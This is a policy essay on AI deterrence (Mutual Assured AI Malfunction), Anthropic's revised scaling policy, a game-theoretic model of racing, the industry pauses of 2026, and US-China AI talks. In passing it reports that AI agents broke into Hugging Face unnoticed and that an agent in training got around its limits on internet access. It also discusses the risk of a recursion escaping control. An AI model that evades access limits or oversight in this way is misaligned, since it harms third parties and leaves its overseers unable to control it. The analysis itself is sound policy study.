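Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that fear of sabotage can hold back the most dangerous AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one.

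On this view, states will respond when a rival tries to dominate others through AI. If the rival loses control of its system, every country is in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain weapons that nobody else can resist. Other states don't need to predict which will happen, because either outcome threatens their survival.

Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. They think people would probably lose control of a recursion run at full speed with today's safeguards.

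They also doubt that a government in a race would be careful enough on its own. Before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They warn that leaders afraid of falling behind in AI might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control.

The threatened responses form a ladder:

| Step | Example |
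|---|---|
| Espionage | Finding out what the rival is building |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly spoiling the training of a model |
| Overt cyberattack | Openly disrupting data centers or their power supply |
| Physical attack | Striking data centers or power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the physical attacks to be unnecessary. They say the threat already exists because nobody can defend a large data center above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction. Any state that bids for dominance should therefore expect others to disable its project.

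On this view, no treaty is necessary because governments only have to recognize that all their projects are vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and neither side could check whether the other was complying.

American policy raises doubts about the claim that governments already face this threat. *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a September 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, contrasts the warning in *Superintelligence Strategy* with a November 2025 executive order in which President Trump compared a national AI program to the Manhattan Project. That program is for using AI in scientific research, so the order does not declare a bid for superintelligence. But Trump has also said that "whoever wins AI wins", and a government that planned to respond to such a race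 with sabotage would have good reason to say so.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja cite no warning from Beijing that it would sabotage a rival's project. They say intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. That is probably true, but secret preparations cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about them.

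### What one estimate implies

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates probabilities for the steps in this argument. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage, though the roles could be reversed. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American development by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that all three hold.

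Delaney reports only that last figure, but his estimates also fix the chances of the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it, but no sabotage causes a long delay | 28% |
| Sabotage causes a long delay, and the United States refuses to back down | 17% |
| Sabotage causes a long delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |

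These are one person's guesses, and a refusal need not lead to war, since the United States might rebuild in better protected places. But if they are right, for every three cases in which sabotage leads to restraint, there would be two in which China has damaged American AI projects and the United States will not back down. Anyone who recommends MAIM has to accept that ratio or explain why it is too pessimistic.

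### Seeing the project and stopping it in time

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. They judge that MAIM fails four of them and that the other three are doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja object that the comparison is unfair because MAIM means stopping a project before it succeeds, not retaliating after an attack. That difference makes some of the conditions irrelevant, such as having weapons that survive a first strike. But a state still has to know about a project to stop it early, and it needs more warning than a state that only has to retaliate.

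Large AI projects are hard to hide completely. They need billions of dollars' worth of chips in data centers that give off a lot of heat, and Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI companies "remarkably lax". But seeing a data center doesn't reveal what its models can do. Rendall and colleagues note that AI, unlike aircraft or missiles, "escapes easy counting", so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that MAIM depends on observing rivals' progress, which is harder than its proponents admit.

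Delaney thinks China would probably follow American progress closely, but he says many influential people there doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. They might see the evidence and misjudge it. Even the developer may not know what its systems are doing. After the break-in at Hugging Face ended, OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents were responsible, even though it had all the records.

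A recursion could also leave little time to act. David Abecassis argues that one could run its course in days or weeks, though Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. Even so, if AI research went ten times faster than now, a government that took three months to notice, decide and act would let the rival make as much progress as it would in two and a half years at today's speed.

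Cutting off electricity may not stop a project either. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) report in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that in two recent events, data centers that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. They studied how American authorities could shut down an AI on American soil, but a foreign attacker who hit a power plant would face the same problem. To stop the project, the attacker might have to strike the data center itself.

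Their study raises another difficulty for MAIM, since a threat works poorly against a government that cannot comply with it. They found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut power to an escaped AI quickly, and that if the company refused to act, the realistic route was through the courts. If Beijing demanded that Washington halt an American company's project, the president might want to comply but be unable to do so before the deadline.

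Hendrycks and Khoja hope sabotage can delay destabilizing projects for some years, until governments can move to a system they can verify. They do not claim it would stop a determined rival for good. A rival that expected attacks would also have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow it down. Their claim is more modest than the original proposal's and easier to defend.

### Whether the rival would believe it

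A threat of sabotage is believable only if the state making it would be better off carrying it out. Let r be the chance, in that state's view, that the rival's project would end in disaster for it, and X the loss it would then suffer. Let s be the chance that sabotage would prevent the disaster, w the chance that sabotage would start a war, and W the cost of the war. Leaving aside smaller costs, sabotage is worthwhile only if

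s × r × X > w × W

Suppose a state thinks a rival's project has a 40% chance of causing a disaster as bad as the war that sabotage might start, and that sabotage would halve that chance. The state should then carry out its threat only if the chance of war is below 20%. These numbers are invented, but Chinese and American leaders would each have to make a similar judgment and guess at the other's.

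The risk of war could look high for several reasons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear strategy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They also note that governments regard training AI models as normal business and missile attacks on data centers as unthinkable. A state that threatened to bomb a data center would have to persuade its rival that it no longer saw things that way.

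The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even very advanced AI would not let one country safely disarm another that had taken care to protect its nuclear weapons. Submarines and mobile launchers can keep moving, and nobody could test a disarming attack before attempting it. If he is right, China would have less reason to risk a war over an American superintelligence, and an American government that agreed with him would not take a Chinese threat of sabotage very seriously.

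But Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection, emphasizes that leaders' false expectations about AI could lead to a preventive attack, meaning an attack to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. He also considers the possibility that Chinese leaders would rather let the Americans go first, steal the results and put them to better use than attack. A comment below Wildeford and Delaney's article counts theft of a model as a kind of MAIM, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft might make domination less likely, but it would leave two countries with a dangerous model instead of one.

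Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms can change quickly once governments understand the stakes. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines, the stated limits that a rival must not cross. American generals have said they might use nuclear weapons in response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said exactly how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

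The power grid example supports vague threats, but everyone would recognize the collapse of a grid, while AI development is gradual. A company might let AI do 60% of its research one year and 80% the next, with people still nominally in charge, and at no point would a foreign government see an obvious reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja's red line of fully autonomous research is clearer than most, but the last few human researchers could be contributing very little long before they left.

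### Whether sabotage would stay limited

The ladder is supposed to make escalation safer. A state could start with minor disruption and see whether the rival slowed down before doing anything worse. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state can use early steps to signal to the rival that it has crossed a line, if talks have failed to do so.

They also say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a state that fears sabotage will be cautious whether or not it could identify the saboteur. These two claims are hard to reconcile. If nobody knows who spoiled a training run, or whether anyone did, the developer learns nothing about China's limits from the failure. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so a developer might dismiss real sabotage as an accident or blame China for its own mistake. To make its limits clear to the United States, China would have to reveal its part in the attack,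 and the US government would then be under pressure to retaliate.

Retaliation in kind might not deter a country that is behind in AI. Mueller argues that such a country might gladly give up its own data centers to destroy a stronger rival's. The leader would then need a more severe threat, unrelated to AI, to protect its projects. Delaney makes a similar point about Russia, which may have more reason than China to attack because it has little prospect of catching up.

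In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (September 2026), the columnist Andreas Kluth compares the AI race to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. He also borrows the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies with matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither could credibly threaten to burn both of them to death, but either could raise the risk of an accidental fire. Sabotage of AI projects is more like this situation than like the relatively stable deterrence of the later Cold War.

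Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of this danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and that a world without MAIM would have the same fears with fewer rules. This is partly fair, since states might attack one another's AI projects even if no one had named the practice. But MAIM also recommends preparations that create risks of their own. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop better cyberattacks against AI projects. Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM should oppose the strictest security for AI companies, so that rivals can see what the companies are doing and disrupt it without missiles. Criminals could exploit the same weaknesses to steal the models.

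### An accident the rival does not expect

A threat can influence only a choice that the rival knows it is making. The company that put an AI system in charge of a power grid after a few weeks of testing would not think it was endangering anyone. OpenAI did not think so in July either, when it believed that its agents had no internet access. Nobody in either position would weigh the risk of foreign sabotage.

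Such accidents are also too small for the threat to be believable. Suppose a reckless deployment has a 10% chance of harming a neighbor, and the harm would be one hundredth as bad as a war. If sabotage would prevent the harm half the time, then under the formula an attack is justified only when the chance of it starting a war is below one in 2,000. No state could be that sure an attack wouldn't start a war, and its rival would know this.

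Defenders of MAIM have a better answer for the largest accidents. A government can threaten to respond to a risky activity instead of the accident itself, much as police punish drunk drivers who have not yet hit anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja propose doing this with recursion. A developer that sincerely believed its recursion was safe would still know that other states objected and might act. Deterrence could then prevent an accident that the rival did not foresee, provided that the accident came from an activity that other states had singled out in advance and could observe.

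Threats would be less necessary against a rival that feared losing control of its own AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines signs that governments see loss of control as increasingly damaging, and argues that this makes a mutual moratorium on superintelligence more likely to serve each state's own interest. If so, convincing a rival that its own project endangers it may achieve as much as threatening it, without the risk of war. However, the rival could easily dismiss a competitor's evidence as a trick.

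### How much one side can do alone

Hendrycks and colleagues sort the tools that would make MAIM more stable according to whether one state can use them by itself:

| Purpose | One state alone | States together |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out about projects | Espionage | Inspections and other verification |
| Stopping them | Sabotage | Off switches under joint control |

The steps in the left-hand column give a government real influence over a foreign project without a signed agreement. But deterrence also requires that the rival understand what would provoke an attack, believe the attack would come, and expect it to end if the project stopped. A government can announce all this by itself, but it cannot make the other government accept that a cyberattack on a data center was a limited warning rather than the start of a war.

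The original proposal calls for each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge and for "formal understandings" that nobody will fortify data centers. In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja write that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They see the threat of sabotage as a way to reach those more stable forms, since a government that fears sabotage has a reason to open its data centers to inspection. Delaney likewise thinks a lasting standoff would depend on verification, because each side would otherwise be tempted to break out in secret first.

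States could also agree on enforcement in advance. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that they publicly agree to punish anyone who races ahead, with a punishment that outweighs the advantage gained. He thinks this would strengthen any other agreement without new mechanisms. A threat of sabotage would have more legitimacy under such an agreement than if one state made it alone, though the states would still have to detect the violation and accept the losses that punishing the violator would cause them.

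Cold War history supports both sides of this argument. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses so that each country would stay vulnerable to the other. Nuclear deterrence survived the US withdrawal from the treaty in 2002, but by then each government had spent decades learning how the other interpreted its threats. Washington and Beijing have no comparable experience with attacks on AI projects.

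## Anthropic's dropped promise to pause and the pressure to race

If an AI company stopped by itself when its work became too dangerous, nobody would need to threaten it. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for its own AI development, and promised not to go ahead without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it replaced that promise with a narrower one. It argued that the world might be less safe if it stopped and its competitors did not.

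### The old promise and the new one

The original policy required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model reached certain levels of ability, such as knowing enough biology to help someone make a weapon. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says the 2024 version maintained its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Williams and Freund also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI.

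No outsider could hold Anthropic to its promise, since the company wrote the policy, judged its own compliance and could change the text. The promise still had some effect. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) said the old one had pushed it to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months.

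Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, and that if one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic admits that this situation had not yet arisen when it withdrew the promise.

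An appendix to the policy lists the cases in which Anthropic still promises to delay. These cases involve "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
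| It has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level has contained the risk | To delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
| The race is close, and at least one competitor is careless or secretive | Nothing, though it may choose to delay |

People who worry about race pressure worry most about a close race with a careless competitor, and Anthropic has promised nothing for that case. It does promise to match its competitors if they can all show they are careful, so "no pause without a lead" is a little unfair as a summary. But one developer that shows nobody its safety work is enough to cancel that promise, and it could be a Chinese company that Anthropic has no means of inspecting. A reliable way to check every developer would therefore restore part of the old promise.

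In its announcement, Anthropic also gives reasons that have little to do with competitors. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a risk threshold. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. Some safeguards were also beyond any company's reach. RAND has said that security strong enough to protect a model from the most capable intelligence services is "currently not possible" and will likely need government help.

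In April, Anthropic (2026) added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it considers a pause appropriate. Every company has that freedom, so the clarification reassures only people who trust Anthropic to use it.

### Why careful teams cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show why developers who all dread a disaster might still risk one. In the model, n teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works well with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

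A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and that all teams have chosen the same s. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth e × s to it. The reduction also has a cost. The team would have won one time in n anyway, and on those occasions a disaster is now more likely by x. Cutting corners therefore pays as long as

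e × s / μ > 1/n

and every team keeps doing it until safety has fallen to

s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take every precaution. With full enmity, safety is simply μ/n.

With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team instead takes every precaution while the other stays at 0.5, the careful team wins only if its capability exceeds the other's by more than 0.5, which happens 12.5% of the time. The other team wins the remaining 87.5%, and half of those wins end in disaster, so the chance of disaster is 43.75%. Armstrong and colleagues don't calculate this case, but it follows from their model.

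| Safety chosen | Team A wins | Team A builds an AI that works | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Team A 1, team B 0.5 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 43.75% |
| Both teams 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

If only team A is careful, it halves its chance of success and lowers the risk by about six percentage points. If both teams are careful, each doubles its chance of success. This is a mutual-restraint problem, and an agreement would benefit both.

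The agreement would still need enforcement, though perhaps not very harsh enforcement. If team B kept its word, team A would gain the most from cheating by lowering its safety to about 0.82. That would raise its chance of success from 50% to about 54% and create a 12% risk of disaster. A fairly small penalty would make cheating not worthwhile, provided somebody noticed it.

Enmity matters a great deal:

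| Enmity | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams take every precaution without any agreement if they consider a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster. Five teams do so only if they are nearly indifferent to who wins. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. They also suggest favoring lines of research in which skill matters more than risk-taking, which the model represents as a higher μ. A μ of 2 removes the danger when two teams are fully hostile.

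The most surprising result is that the risk is lowest when neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. If each team learns its own capability, the risk with two fully hostile teams rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak gambles. The risk is also 67% if both capabilities are public, because a leader with a competitor close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. With an enmity of 0.5, the risk is zero if capabilities are hidden, 56% if each team knows only its own and 42% if both know both. The 50% figure assumes hidden capabilities, which no longer fits the industry, because AI companies in 2026 publish their test scores and study everyone else's.

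### Whether pausing alone would backfire

Anthropic claims that a careful developer that stops may leave the world less safe. In the two-team example, suppose team B's safety stays at 0.5 whatever team A does. If team A leaves the race, team B is certain to win and the risk is 50%. If team A stays and takes every precaution, the risk is 43.75%. The risk is lowest, at about 42.6%, when team A's safety level is about 0.83, because being slightly less careful makes team A more likely to win. The example supports Anthropic's claim, but staying in the race lowers the risk by at most about seven percentage points, so most of the danger remains.

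The conclusion reverses if the remaining teams respond when one leaves. A team with no rivals has no reason to cut corners, so if one of two teams leaves and the other knows it, the risk falls to zero. If one of three leaves, the risk falls from 67% to 50%. Whether a pause would backfire therefore depends on whether the remaining developers cut fewer corners or carry on as before. Anthropic assumes they would carry on, which is plausible in a field with several strong companies, where losing one changes little for the rest.

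Every other developer can make the same argument for staying in the race. A company can wrongly believe that it is the most careful, and if every company believes this about itself, none of them will pause. Anthropic's policy would be more convincing if someone other than Anthropic judged whether its competitors were less careful.

### The pauses of 2026

In the model, no team slows down unless the others do. In 2026 the two leading American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, both slowed some of their work. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused most of the training and testing in which its most capable models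 used tools. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks over the summer.

Anthropic went further in November. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the company postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to add more than 100. It also decided that, during the first 14 days of any new model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on more capable models, except for safety work. Amodei presented these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

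Accounts differ on how he described the six-week delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile write-up, quotes him as calling it "very substantial", while Diario TI reports that he conceded it was small. Both report that he thinks American companies are usually only a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead, a real sacrifice for a company that expects to need the lead.

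Parekh (2026), a technology newsletter writer, reports that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's price is weak evidence against the idea that markets punish any company that slows down.

The pauses show that Armstrong and colleagues somewhat overstate the pressure to race. The teams in their model lose only by losing the race or by causing a disaster that hurts everyone equally. A real company can also be sued, investigated or abandoned by customers when its agents break into other people's computers, so it has its own reasons to stop and fix the problem. OpenAI had just had such an incident. A company has much less reason to pause over a danger that has not appeared yet, or one that would mostly hurt people in other countries. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of restraint, because by Amodei's account no incident forced it.

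The pauses were also short, and not every company paused. By the end of November OpenAI had classified a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at the "high" level for the ability to improve AI itself, according to Diario TI, so its work on stronger models had evidently continued. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a rough indication of how long a company thinks it can wait alone. In the same announcement Amodei proposed a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long.

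### Who wants to race

An agreement solves the two-team problem because both teams fear disaster equally and would rather be careful together. Karnofsky, the early advocate of defensive deployment, argued in 2025 that in reality many developers want to race and would do so even if their competitors offered to stop. If he is right, the industry's speed is not simply a coordination failure, meaning a result that nobody wants and that everyone would change if they could act together.

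Developers' beliefs about the danger can produce this. If the two teams in the example think the risk is only a tenth of what it is, both drop every precaution and disaster is certain. Yet each believes that it has a 45% chance of building an AI that works, and that an agreement on full safety would raise this only to 50%. If the agreement meant a year's delay, each might refuse it in good faith. Such developers would need evidence about the danger before a promise from their competitors meant much to them. A government could also overrule them, but only within its own country.

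Karnofsky led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, so he has a stake in the question, and his view makes the old promise look naive. The industry's response in September 2026 counts partly against him. When Amodei called for a slower pace, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Leaders who say they would slow down if others did are describing a coordination failure. But expressing support doesn't commit them to slowing down, and Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta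 had on its own delayed a model over safety concerns.

Other skeptics doubt the need to race. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence. Alberto, taking Amodei's worries at face value, thinks China is so far behind that the West could slow down without losing its lead. Armstrong and colleagues also assume a single winner, whereas in 2026 a leading company's advantage lasts a few months. If second place is nearly as good as first, enmity is low, and in the two-team example both sides would choose to be careful.

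The best reply to these doubts is that AI may soon speed up its own development, so a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can close it. There is some evidence that this is beginning. METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had nearly doubled in a year, mainly because the company was using its own AI, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Diario TI. That is still far from a lead that nobody can close. It resembles the doubling that defines a "highly capable" model in Anthropic's policy, but the two comparisons use different starting points.

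Governments may race even if there is no prize for winning. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the outcome depends largely on whether governments fear losing control of AI more than losing to a rival. A president who believes that the winner of AI wins everything will strongly want to keep a rival from winning, which Armstrong and colleagues call high enmity, even if that belief is wrong.

### Calls to slow down together

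In July 2026 the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" urged a joint slowdown. Amodei (2026) took up the phrase that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026 he thought models were strong enough. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well.

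He proposed three steps, and each needs the consent of more parties than the one before:

| Step | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's | The company |
| Companies in democracies set common standards and limit the pace of progress | Competing companies, with government help because some such agreements are legally difficult |
| Democracies coordinate with authoritarian governments | Rival states |

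Anthropic took the first step alone and OpenAI soon promised to match it, which is some evidence that one company can lead others by example. But both have been slow to follow through. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that both companies have given evaluators access, but not the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic also withheld from publication much of the evidence behind METR's findings about the company, for commercial reasons.

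The second step met political resistance. President Trump refused a slowdown, and the accord that he and six technology companies signed on 29 September is voluntary. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked why anyone should let the industry regulate itself, and noted that the company calling for restraint was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. That doesn't make Amodei wrong, but a slowdown that keeps companies in their current positions benefits the leader, and a company trying to catch up will probably recognize this.

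The third step fared no better at first. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while denying it advanced chips. He also wants any slowdown to leave the United States and its allies ahead, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Beijing would have to accept second place in return for safety. Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues, the export controls may both lengthen the lead and raise the enmity, which have opposite effects on the risk.

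On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moved from voluntary steps to legislation. According to Diario TI's summary, developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models and could block them. The law would also require outside evaluators and the 60- to 90-day wait before a much stronger model could help build its successors. Companies could not go beyond certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei did not specify the levels. He argued that self-regulation is not enough because one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone. This is the weakest-link argument from Anthropic's policy, used here to support government regulation.

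Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a rival plan in which companies agree on standards among themselves and the government has no specific role. The two leading companies both asked for limits on the same day but disagreed about who should enforce them. The two-team example gives some reason to prefer Amodei's version, because the teams' agreement needed somebody to detect and punish cheating, and competitors are poorly placed to do either.

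According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei's plan offered no check on the officials who would hold the power to stop AI, and that large companies would end up writing the rules. Charlie Bullock of the legal research organization LawAI said that Anthropic's lobbying aimed at minimal oversight, whatever the essays proposed. An Anthropic draft bill that became known in October would have overridden state laws, while the November essay proposes leaving states free to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that safety experts think the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control.

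Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if China paused as well, so Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favor a pause that included everyone. If he would, verified limits could change Anthropic's conduct. Otherwise, he would oppose a full stop even under a perfect treaty, though perhaps not a slower pace.

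Amodei's law would bind American developers but not Chinese ones. He estimates that the best American models are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each new generation of models had to wait two to three months and Chinese companies did not slow down, the lead would last two to six generations. It would probably last longer, because safety work would continue during the wait, developers could still use their older models for research, and Chinese companies that learn by copying American models would have less to copy.

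## The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They have no agreement on how fast either may develop AI.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

The two governments held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao is deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing. When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to resume the talks. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that, before the leaders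 met, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

Xi's state visit to Washington lasted from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own list of results, and the passages on AI are nearly identical:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
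| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Warnings | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |

The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept writing "AI". Neither list defines an incident, which matters more than the difference in wording, which is probably minor. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an analysis for the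 Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organization.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks were meant to get the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents and exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

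Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump called minimal safeguards a good thing. When a reporter asked what they would be, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

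Bessent described the most specific result a day later, telling CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", The Straits Times reported. Xi's published remark on human control is much more general, and the United States had not yet released its own account of the talks when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. The agreement Bessent described would cover far more than the one President Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024, which was that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But he did not explain what makes an operation "major" or what the person would have to do, so an officer who approves a machine's plan in ten seconds might count as involved.

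The November exchange therefore took place at least between the two presidents. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session, or whether they exchanged the testing methods Bessent had described. Both leaders have said they will meet again in December at the G20 summit, at Trump's Doral resort in Miami, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Reports of that plan mention no AI agenda. Any progress on the channel would more likely come from the leaders' meeting than from the G20, since the United States has asked the group not to govern AI.

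### What the channel would need

Suppose an AI agent from a Shanghai laboratory accidentally gets into an American hospital's network. The laboratory has to notice and tell its government, and officials in Beijing have to decide that the incident is serious enough to report. Someone in Washington has to understand the message and reach the hospital, and then both sides have to work out what happened. If any step fails, the hospital has to deal with the intrusion on its own.

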